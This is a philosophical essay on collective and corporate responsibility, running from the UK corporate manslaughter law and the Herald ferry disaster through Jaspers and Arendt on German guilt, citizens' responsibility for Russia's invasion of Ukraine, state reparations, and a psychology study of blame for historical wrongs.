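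In 1996 the Law Commission proposed a new offence of corporate killing, based on management failures rather than the guilt of one senior person. Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act in 2007, after further reports and the problems with the identification doctrine that Marson and Ferris (2019) describe in *Corporate Manslaughter*. The Act came into force in April 2008.

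Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior managers run its activities must be a substantial element in the breach, but the prosecution need not show that any one of them is guilty of manslaughter. A jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that were likely to have encouraged the failure. Individuals can't commit this offence or be accomplices to it, though prosecutors can still charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

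A prosecution over the Herald would have been much more likely to succeed under this law. Jurors could have considered the directors' neglect, the joking replies and the conflicting orders together, and decided whether they were bad enough to convict the company. Critics complain that the requirement about senior managers brings back part of the old problem, because a large company can leave safety to junior staff. But senior managers who delegate a dangerous job and never check on it have organised it badly.

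The first conviction came in 2011. Alexander Wright, a young geologist, had died when the unsupported sides of a trial pit collapsed on him. The court fined his employer, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, £385,000, payable over ten years. In 2015 a jury convicted a larger firm, CAV Aerospace, after a stack of metal fell on a worker at a subsidiary's warehouse. Like the ferry company, CAV had received repeated warnings about the danger.

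By 2025 the courts had convicted a few dozen organisations, most of them small or medium-sized companies. Many had an owner who ran everything, so the courts might have convicted some of them under the old rule. Large public bodies have been harder to convict. In 2016 a judge stopped the first trial of a National Health Service trust, over the death of a woman who had just given birth. In June 2025 a jury acquitted another trust, North East London, of corporate manslaughter over the death of Alice Figueiredo, a 22-year-old patient on a psychiatric ward, but convicted it of a health and safety offence. The police investigation into the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in 2017, also covers corporate manslaughter. In 2024 the police expected no charging decisions before the end of 2026.

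According to the Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability*, a 2023 Act loosened the identification doctrine for certain economic offences. A company can be guilty of fraud, for example, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to crimes in general. The rule still requires a guilty individual, so it would not have helped convict the company in the Herald case.

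### Directors, crew, cleaners and shareholders

We can't tell from a company's guilt which of its people are to blame. List thinks individuals can be responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the company's acts (as managers and officers do), authorised them (as directors do), or designed the organisation.

The ferry company's directors had authority over safety and neglected it, so they are to blame even though none of them went near the doors. The managers who rejected the indicator lights are to blame for ignoring a clear warning. Sabel and Lewry deserve some blame for not checking, though less than they would if the company had given them a sensible system. Stanley failed to do a simple, important job, but it would be unfair to treat him as the main culprit, since a decent system would have allowed for a man oversleeping.

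A woman who cleaned the company's offices in Dover is not to blame at all. She worked for the same company as the directors, but she had no part in running the ships and no reason to know about the doors. A cleaner on board who saw the doors open as the ship left and told nobody would bear some blame, but so would a passenger who did the same.

People who make decisions in groups sometimes say that their own vote made no difference. Suppose all five directors of a company vote against the lights, when three votes would have been enough. None of them could have changed the result alone, just as no single airman could have saved Dresden. List mentions a test under which this is no excuse. By this test, a person contributes to a result if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Three votes were enough and two were not, so each vote was a necessary part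 of a set of three, and every director contributed.

In other cases the company may be at fault even though no individual is, as with the three managers if their mistakes were all reasonable. An individual can also be to blame when the company isn't. If a company has good lights, clear orders and regular checks, and a drunken captain disconnects the alarm and sails with the doors open, the fault may be entirely his. At the activity centre, both the company and its managing director were guilty. The jury in the North East London case decided separately on the trust and a ward manager, whom it acquitted of manslaughter but convicted of failing to take reasonable care of patients.

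Blaming the company doesn't reduce the blame its directors deserve, even if formulas for dividing blame among bystanders have merit. A director can't defend himself by pointing out that the whole company was sloppy, because part of his job was to make it less so.

Shareholders usually lose money without being to blame. If a court fines a company, its shares lose value, and a retired teacher whose pension fund owns some loses a little money. Her loss is a matter of liability, like the insurer's duty to pay for the dishonest employee in Feinberg's example. The loss is not especially unfair, because she accepted that risk in return for a share of the profits, but nobody should resent her for the deaths. A large investor who knew about the earlier sailings and pressed the board for faster departures would be to blame for that pressure.

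Fining a company may hurt people who had no connection to it at the time of the wrongdoing. P&O had taken over the ferry company's parent group only a few weeks before the disaster, so a fine would have fallen largely on shareholders who had owned none of it when the managers rejected the request for indicator lights. Fines can also cost employees their jobs and raise prices for customers. In the Cotswold case, the judge accepted that the fine might put the company out of business. Since a company has no welfare of its own, all the hardship of punishing it falls on people, many of them innocent. The 2007 Act therefore also allows judges to order a convicted organisation to correct the failure that led to the death, or to publicise its conviction.

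## Germans after 1945: what citizens answer for

In the summer of 1945, unsigned posters went up in German towns and villages, showing photographs from Belsen with the words "You are the guilty!" Their accusation applied to anyone who walked past, whereas the Nuremberg judges would later declare only certain organisations criminal. Wolbring, in *Nationales Stigma und persönliche Schuld*, argues that this campaign was probably the decisive way Germans encountered the charge of collective guilt. In London, The Observer's *The Guilt* (1945) had remarked in April that many of the facts about the camps were not new. If so, it was fair to ask what people in Munich had known.

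"You" could mean each reader, or Germany. A state can be an agent for the same reasons a company can, since its government gathers information, decides and acts. So it is literally true that Germany invaded Poland and murdered the Jews of Europe. But this does not settle what an individual citizen, such as a baker in Hanover, had to answer for.

### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers addressed the accusation in lectures at Heidelberg in the winter of 1945–46, published as *The Question of German Guilt*. The Nazis had removed him from his university post in 1937, and his wife was Jewish. He thought people were using the word "guilt" for four different things, each with its own judge.

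| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable acts that break the law | A court | Punishment |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victor, ideally restrained by law and prudence | Reparations and loss of political power |
| Moral | Whatever one did oneself, even under orders | One's own conscience, and close friends | Penance and renewal |
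| Metaphysical | Staying alive while others were murdered, without having risked everything to stop it | God | Humility |

Jaspers then asked what the posters meant. If they meant that Germans must answer for the acts of a regime they had tolerated, he fully agreed. He also thought it true that Germans had supported the regime or stood by during its crimes, but he did not think a stranger could formally charge them with it. If the posters meant that most Germans had committed crimes themselves, they were wrong. He called it inhuman to say that Germans were an inferior nation.

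Jaspers's "political guilt" is really liability. It falls on people who opposed Hitler as well as those who cheered him, and it implies nothing about anyone's character. Jaspers made the victor the judge of this liability, which explains who could make Germany pay in 1945 but poorly explains what Germany owed. Poland's claim to compensation for the destruction of Warsaw would have been just as valid if Germany had won the war.

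Jaspers's view of moral guilt is also too narrow. He wanted to stop the occupying powers from demanding repentance, which nobody can produce on command. But suppose a woman returns from a camp and meets the neighbour who reported her to the Gestapo and now wears her coat. She can reasonably resent the neighbour without being her friend. Her resentment requires only a judgment about what the neighbour did, and Jaspers did allow outsiders to judge particular acts.

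Jaspers thought that all human beings owe one another a solidarity they hardly ever live up to. He traced metaphysical guilt to this failure, not to nationality, and thought that someone who watches a murder and survives feels it even if dying would have saved nobody. Many survivors of shipwrecks and bombings know this feeling, and we don't think they have done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead presents metaphysical guilt as guilt for who one is, which can spread to every member of a community that stands by during a crime. But Jaspers left the judgment to God, so nobody else can use metaphysical guilt as a ground for blame.

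*The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, a later conversation between Jaspers and Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of the magazine *Der Spiegel*, discusses how much ordinary people could have understood. Jaspers held that everyone could have known that the state was criminal. Augstein replied that there had been plenty to reassure people, including treaties with foreign governments, the Olympic Games, and churches that urged loyalty and blessed weapons. Jaspers conceded the facts, and in most cases he spoke only of political liability. This seems too lenient towards adults who saw their Jewish neighbours taken away and chose not to think about it, because they were personally at fault, though less so than the murderers.

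### Arendt on guilt and membership

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had studied with Jaspers and fled Germany in 1933, distinguished more sharply between guilt and responsibility. Replying to Feinberg in 1968, she agreed that people can be responsible for things they have not done but cannot be guilty of them. She argued that guilt refers to an act, so only the person who did it can be guilty. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote. She thought that the cry "We are all guilty", which had sounded noble in post-war Germany, had mainly helped the people who really were guilty.

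Arendt held that political responsibility comes from belonging to a community that members, unlike business partners, cannot leave simply by choosing to. A new government inherits its predecessors' debts and misdeeds along with their territory. Her example was Napoleon, who said he assumed responsibility for everything France had done from Charlemagne to Robespierre.

In Arendt's view, people can escape this responsibility only by leaving the community, and most who leave join another and become answerable for its wrongs instead. Refugees and stateless people are the exception. They have nothing to answer for politically because no government acts in their name, but Arendt did not think anyone should envy them. Herzog describes her account of Jewish refugees who had lost their place in any political community, some of whom killed themselves.

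*Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility* notes that Arendt and Jaspers gave much the same answer to the Allies' question. Both thought that citizens owed reparations because they were members of the state, and that owing them did not make a person blameworthy. They differed over guilt, because Arendt rejected the idea of a guilt that all human beings share.

Arendt also worried about how to find the guilty. Near the end of the war, in *Approaches to the "German Problem"* (1945), she complained that people were treating a struggle against a movement as an old-fashioned war between nations. According to *Arendt's Solidarity*, she expected that nobody would be able to separate war criminals neatly from everyone else afterwards, partly because members of the resistance had needed to talk and act exactly like Nazis to survive. This lack of clear evidence is a reason to be slow to accuse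 a particular German, but it doesn't justify accusing all Germans.

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture, Arendt also rejected the excuse of obedience to a dictator. She argued that only children obey, and that an adult who is said to obey actually supports whoever gives the orders. A ruler is helpless if enough people refuse to take part. This is a fair reply to an official who says he only did his job, but it is much less fair to a shopkeeper who kept quiet because the Gestapo had arrested his brother. His silence gave the regime very little support, and speaking up might have gotten him killed.

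### Is collective responsibility barbarous?

H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948 with the Germans in mind, called collective responsibility "barbarous". The Nazis themselves had done what he feared. After Herschel Grynszpan, a 17-year-old Polish Jew, shot a German diplomat in Paris in November 1938, the German government organised a pogrom and then fined the country's Jews a billion marks.

Lewis's charge is right about blame and about fines like the one imposed on Germany's Jews for Grynszpan's shooting. They had no institution that had decided on the shooting, and Grynszpan had no authority to act for them. The charge is less convincing against reparations from a state. If West Germany paid for what the Reich had stolen, its taxpayers bore some of the cost without being accused of the theft.

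Lewis also claimed that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong, which would acquit every sincere Nazi. A guard who had persuaded himself that murder was his duty had usually avoided much evidence and ignored much suffering, and we can blame him for that as well as for the murders.

The Serbian philosopher Ljiljana Radenovic made a similar case against collective responsibility in Belgrade in April 1999, during NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia. In notes published in English as *On Collective Responsibility* (2024), she wrote that "some are responsible" very easily turns into "all are responsible", which people then use to justify hatred. Philosophers often say that states are good candidates for responsibility because they have clear procedures for making decisions. Radenovic replied that if the procedures are clear, we can find out who made the decision and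 blame that person.

We should certainly name the guilty individuals, and blaming "Serbia" or "Germany" has often spared the people in charge. But a list of guilty ministers doesn't settle who will pay to rebuild a hospital. The ministers may be dead, and they could never have afforded it. Only the state has the money, which it raises from people whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing.

### Who takes part in what a state does?

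Suppose a democracy invades its neighbour without provocation. Hanna voted for the government and cheers the invasion. Paul voted against it and marches against the war. Lena is six. Viktor lives in a dictatorship that has also started a war, and he has never had a say in its government. Three philosophers offer accounts of what these people answer for.

In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak builds on Kutz's idea that people take part in a group act when they mean to do their share of it. Most citizens of a democracy, she argues, see themselves as helping to maintain their state when they pay taxes, vote and obey the law. If they do this willingly, they should accept a share of the costs when the state does wrong, and the state need not work out how much each of them contributed. So Paul has to pay as well as Hanna, because although he opposes the war, he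 willingly helps to maintain the state that is fighting it.

People can take part in their country willingly even if they could not have refused. A man who enjoys a party so much that he never notices the door is locked is still staying willingly. In the same way, a woman who could not afford to leave the country she was born in may still be glad to do her part in it. A member of a persecuted minority who obeys the law only from fear does not take part willingly and owes nothing.

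In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith accepts that states are agents but argues that they do not act through ordinary citizens. The state consists of the government and the public servants who carry out its decisions. Hanna only chose between two or three parties, each with a hundred policies. The voters did not form a plan together and could not have given the army an order. On this account, neither Hanna nor Paul is to blame for the invasion, although a general may be.

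This is persuasive about most voters, but it seems to need two qualifications. If a party campaigned mainly on a promise to invade, people who knowingly voted for it helped bring the invasion about, as someone may help with a robbery without belonging to the gang. Working for the state also can't be enough for blame, because a nurse in a public hospital has no more to do with the invasion than the cleaner in Dover had to do with the ferry's doors.

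David Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) is about nations, communities with a shared identity that may or may not have their own state. He offers two models. In the first, the like-minded group, a nation resembles a mob whose members have the same aims and encourage one another, so even someone who only shouts shares responsibility for the damage. In the second, the cooperative practice, a nation resembles a factory that its workers own. The majority votes to keep a cheap process that pollutes a river. The minority wanted a cleaner one, but they share the profits and had a fair chance to persuade the others, so they must help pay for the clean-up.

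Miller says this kind of responsibility concerns who bears the costs and does not always bring blame. The models still give different results.

| | Pasternak: shares the costs? | Lawford-Smith: to blame for the state's act? | Miller, like-minded group | Miller, cooperative practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna, the supporter | Yes | No | Responsible | Responsible |
| Paul, the dissenter | Yes, if he otherwise takes part willingly | No | Not if he rejects the aims and has done what he reasonably could | Responsible |
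| Lena, the child | Not yet | No | No | Not yet, as she has had no say |
| Viktor, under a dictatorship | Only if he takes part willingly | No, unless he works for the regime | Responsible if he shares and encourages its aims | No |

The like-minded model is the least convincing. Jaspers warned that nothing is true of every member of a nation, and that people who speak the same language can be complete strangers. Even when an opinion is widespread, Viktor holding it at his kitchen table is very different from him shouting it in a mob, where the man with the brick can hear him. If he praises the war to young men deciding whether to enlist, we can blame him for that.

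The cooperative model explains well why Paul should pay. He uses the roads, and his vote counted as much as Hanna's. It also explains why German Jews could not have owed anything for what Germany did after 1933, since the state had taken away both their share of the benefits and their say. But Paul can't be to blame for the invasion merely because he was outvoted. As Radenovic notes, a dissenter can still take part in the practice he opposes. Marching in protest would not excuse Paul for assembling missiles.

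The table oversimplifies Lena's case. The state will borrow money to pay its reparations, and in twenty years she will be helping to repay the loan. She did nothing to deserve this, and none of the three accounts implies that she did. But she will also inherit the state's schools and railways, and nobody has found a way to pass on a state's property without also passing on its debts.

### Free to join and free to leave

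Narveson asks whether members of groups such as men are free to join and to leave, and the same test applies to citizens. The test has four grades, and he thinks responsibility diminishes from the first to the last.

| Entry | Exit | An example among citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Free | An immigrant who takes citizenship and could easily go home |
| Not chosen | Free | Someone born in an open country, with savings and a useful profession |
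| Chosen | Not free | An American who moved to the Soviet Union in the 1930s, became a citizen and then could not get out |
| Not chosen | Not free | An East German after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 |

Most Germans in 1943 belonged in the last row. Many who might have left earlier lacked money, a visa or a country that would take them.

The order of the middle rows is open to dispute, since the American chose the country and may have known something about it. The ability to leave is also a matter of degree. An unmarried 25-year-old programmer can leave a country more easily than a farmer with a sick mother, even if the border is open to both. And leaving is sometimes the wrong thing to ask of people, because if every German who hated Hitler had emigrated in 1933, nobody would have been left to hide people from the Nazis.

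How much we can infer from someone's staying in a group depends on how free he was to leave, but we have to judge what he did there separately. Narveson thinks people should bear responsibility in proportion to what they contributed. An East German border guard who shot a fugitive was to blame for the shooting, even though he belonged to a group of the fourth grade, which members neither chose to join nor were free to leave.

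### Russians and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made these questions urgent again. Many Western politicians called it Putin's war. In *Russia's War* (2023), the British researcher Jade McGlynn argued that this excuses too many people. She wrote that many Russians accept the state's stories about Ukraine, some because they find them comforting, and that the war depends on millions who go along with it. In a 2022 article, the anthropologist Jeremy Morris, who has spent years doing fieldwork in provincial Russia, instead described the public mood as "defensive consolidation". By his account, people who had not wanted the war drew together once it began because they were anxious about what defeat would do to them and their country.

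Polls can't easily settle this, because people may be afraid to answer honestly. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tried to get around this in 2022 with a list experiment on about 3,000 Russians. Participants saw a list of policies and said only how many they supported. The list included the war for only half the sample, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who support the war without revealing any individual's view. By this method, 61 per cent supported it, compared with 71 per cent when asked directly.

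So fear explained some of the support, but not most of it. The method doesn't show what that "support" consisted of. The Public Sociology Laboratory, a research group that interviewed Russians during the war, found many who neither backed it eagerly nor opposed it. These people said the war must have been unavoidable, or that ordinary people couldn't understand such things. McGlynn and Morris may be describing many of the same people. They disagree partly about whether going along with a war out of anxiety is a fault.

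Citizens can be to blame for going along with their state's wrongdoing, but it matters what they would risk by refusing. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, and in the first year the police detained nearly 20,000 people at protests and for other anti-war statements. A woman in Kazan who says nothing about the invasion at work is not to blame for it, but if she reports a colleague for criticizing it, she is to blame for what happens to him. A man who volunteers to fight for a large bonus, when he could have stayed at home, is to blame for joining an unjust war, and a television presenter who tells him that Ukraine is full of Nazis shares the blame for his joining.

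On Lawford-Smith's account, most Russians are not to blame for the invasion itself. Under Miller's cooperative model, they do not share responsibility for it either, because they had no fair chance to change the policy. On Pasternak's account, Russians who are proud to do their part for the state would share responsibility, but those who feel trapped in it would not, even though both groups pay their taxes in the same way.

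Travel restrictions raise the same difficulty. In 2022 the Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas, called for an end to tourist visas for Russians, arguing that visiting Europe is a privilege, not a human right. Supporters added that a ban would make Russians feel some of the war's effects. Critics answered that it would trap people who wanted to escape the regime. A country can have good reasons for limiting visas, such as the fear of spies. But to justify a ban on the grounds that Russians deserve it, a government needs evidence about each applicant beyond their nationality.

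The United Nations General Assembly resolved in November 2022 that Russia must make reparation for the damage in Ukraine. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners put the cost of recovery and reconstruction at $524 billion over ten years, or about $3,600 for every person in Russia. That figure makes more sense as the debt of a state that destroyed other people's houses than as a measure of guilt, because it is the same for Putin, a dissident in a penal colony and a baby in Omsk. The dissident has a real complaint about paying, but so does a family in Kharkiv whose house is gone, because they bear the loss if Russia doesn't pay.

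Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Using that money would at least avoid billing each household, although Russians would lose whatever the reserves might have bought them.

### The debts of a state, and the people who inherit them

The review essay *The Guilt of Nations?* (2003) recalls the warning in Exodus that children will suffer for their fathers' sins, to the third and fourth generation, and says that people now tend to resist this idea. A German born in 1990 is not guilty of anything that happened in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Janna Thompson agrees that not having been born seems a very good reason to deny responsibility.

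A state can still owe a debt after the people responsible for it have died. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel three billion marks in goods and services, and in 2010 Germany made the last payments on bonds it had issued to finance reparations for the First World War. Nobody alive in 2010 had been responsible for invading Belgium in 1914. Taxpayers paid because the German state owed the money, much as they would have paid for a bridge that an earlier government had built on credit.

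Maeve McKeown (2021) defends reparations for slavery and other racial abuses on this basis. The state that protected slavery by law still exists, so it can still owe something for having done so. The argument does not require showing that any living person did wrong, or that all white people belong to a group that can act. Making recent immigrants pay as well seems no more unfair than having them pay interest on money the state borrowed before they came. The argument leaves open how large the debt is after 160 years and who should receive the payments. It is also harder to apply where the state has disappeared, as Rome has, or where private traders did most of the harm.

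### Taint, shame and membership guilt

Some people feel they have a share in their country's crimes even though they know they did nothing. The philosophers Larry May and Juha Räikkä call such a share moral taint. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes it as being "dirtied" by association with what one's community has done, but he applies the idea only where a person has a strong causal connection with the harm. May applies it much more widely, and thinks that people who see their own standing as tied to their group's will be more willing to oppose evils that only a group can prevent.

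Even if May's hope is justified, it is a reason to encourage a feeling and doesn't show that the feeling is accurate. Critics object that taint has nothing to do with what a person could control. They also cite John Rawls's insistence that justice must treat persons as separate. A man who discovers that his grandfather bought the family's house for almost nothing from fleeing Jews may well feel that something is wrong with living in it, and he has a reason to look for the owners' heirs. If he does, it is hard to see what taint is left on him.

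Shame fits such cases better than guilt. People can be ashamed of a drunken father or an ugly home town, because shame concerns how one appears and what one is connected with, while guilt concerns what one has done. When a young German abroad says she feels guilty about the Holocaust, she may be ashamed, or sad, or aware of duties her Swiss friend doesn't have.

Margaret Gilbert thinks people who are jointly committed to a group can feel what she calls membership guilt, which is guilt over what *we* did and doesn't imply that the person who feels it did anything wrong. Christopher Kutz objected that only a group's members, not the group itself, can respond with feeling. Gilbert answers that a group feels guilt when its members are jointly committed to feeling it as a body. Her account explains why one person can express remorse on behalf of others, though it sounds strange to call such a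 commitment a feeling.

In December 1970 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, knelt before the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto. Brandt had fled from the Nazis in 1933 and worked against them from Norway, so he had no personal guilt to express. The gesture made sense because he knelt on Germany's behalf, as its head of government. A tourist from Hamburg who knelt there might have been just as sincere, but he could not have apologised for anyone else.

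Farid Abdel-Nour, a political theorist, links responsibility for the past to national pride. Someone who says "we" about her country's cathedrals and victories can't consistently say "they" about its massacres. This is a good argument against selective memory, but it can't establish guilt, because being proud of a cathedral doesn't mean one helped build it. And no one should demand that others feel guilty. In a 2025 poll for the German foundation Remembrance, Responsibility and Future, 45 per cent said it made them angry that people still hold the crimes against the Jews against the Germans. Some may have wanted to forget the crimes, but others may have been objecting to the accusation of collective guilt, which Jaspers and Arendt had also rejected.

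### What makes people blame the living for the dead

Psychological theories of blame usually start with who caused a harm or could have prevented it, but nobody alive today could have caused or prevented slavery. In *When the Specter of the Past Haunts Current Groups*, Vallabha, Doriscar and Brandt (2024) studied why people blame present groups anyway. They asked 518 Americans online and 495 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a group's present members deserve blame for a historical wrong. Each participant rated ten wrongs from a list of 25 that ranged from the Roman massacres in Gaul to apartheid.

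The answers covered the whole scale. People blamed a present group more if they believed it was closely connected to the group that did the wrong, the victims' group was still suffering, the present group still benefited, and it had failed to put things right. The sense of connection mattered most. Each extra point of perceived connection went with about 0.3 points more blame, after allowing for the other three beliefs and for how harmful, recent and familiar the event seemed. People blamed their own group less than others did, but the same beliefs generally predicted their answers.

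These results can't show whether the beliefs caused the blame or people chose beliefs to suit it. Vallabha and colleagues therefore ran two experiments about invented groups, with 598 and 605 new participants. In one example, a group had driven another from its homeland; in another, it had forbidden the other group to own land. The researchers varied the descriptions at random, and participants rated blame and whether the present group should pay compensation. The table shows how many points each detail added or subtracted on the seven-point scales, with the first experiment's result listed first.

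| What participants read about the groups today | Effect on blame | Effect on support for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoers' group has kept its values | +0.34, +0.24 | +0.14, +0.11 |
| It has given aid to the victims' group | −0.32, −0.40 | −0.35, −0.32 |
| The victims' group is badly off, not well off | +0.33, +0.28 | +0.71, +0.54 |
| The wrongdoers' group is badly off, not well off | −0.08, −0.16 | −0.54, −0.44 |

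Most of the effects on blame are about a third of a point or less, and the first figure in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Whether the wrong had affected ten thousand people or a hundred million made no reliable difference to blame.

Some participants who blamed present members for the original harm may have been objecting to how the group behaves now. If a group has kept the values that led it to seize land, or refuses to help people who are still poor because of the seizure, its present members may be doing something wrong. The questionnaire had no separate question where participants could say so.

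Their support for compensation, by contrast, depended most on how badly off the victims' group was and how well the other group could afford to pay, and much less on whether the wrongdoers' values had survived. People who supported compensation also tended to assign more blame, so the two judgments were not entirely separate. But they seem to have grasped that a group can owe something because it is rich and others are still poor, even if its members no longer resemble the people who did the harm.
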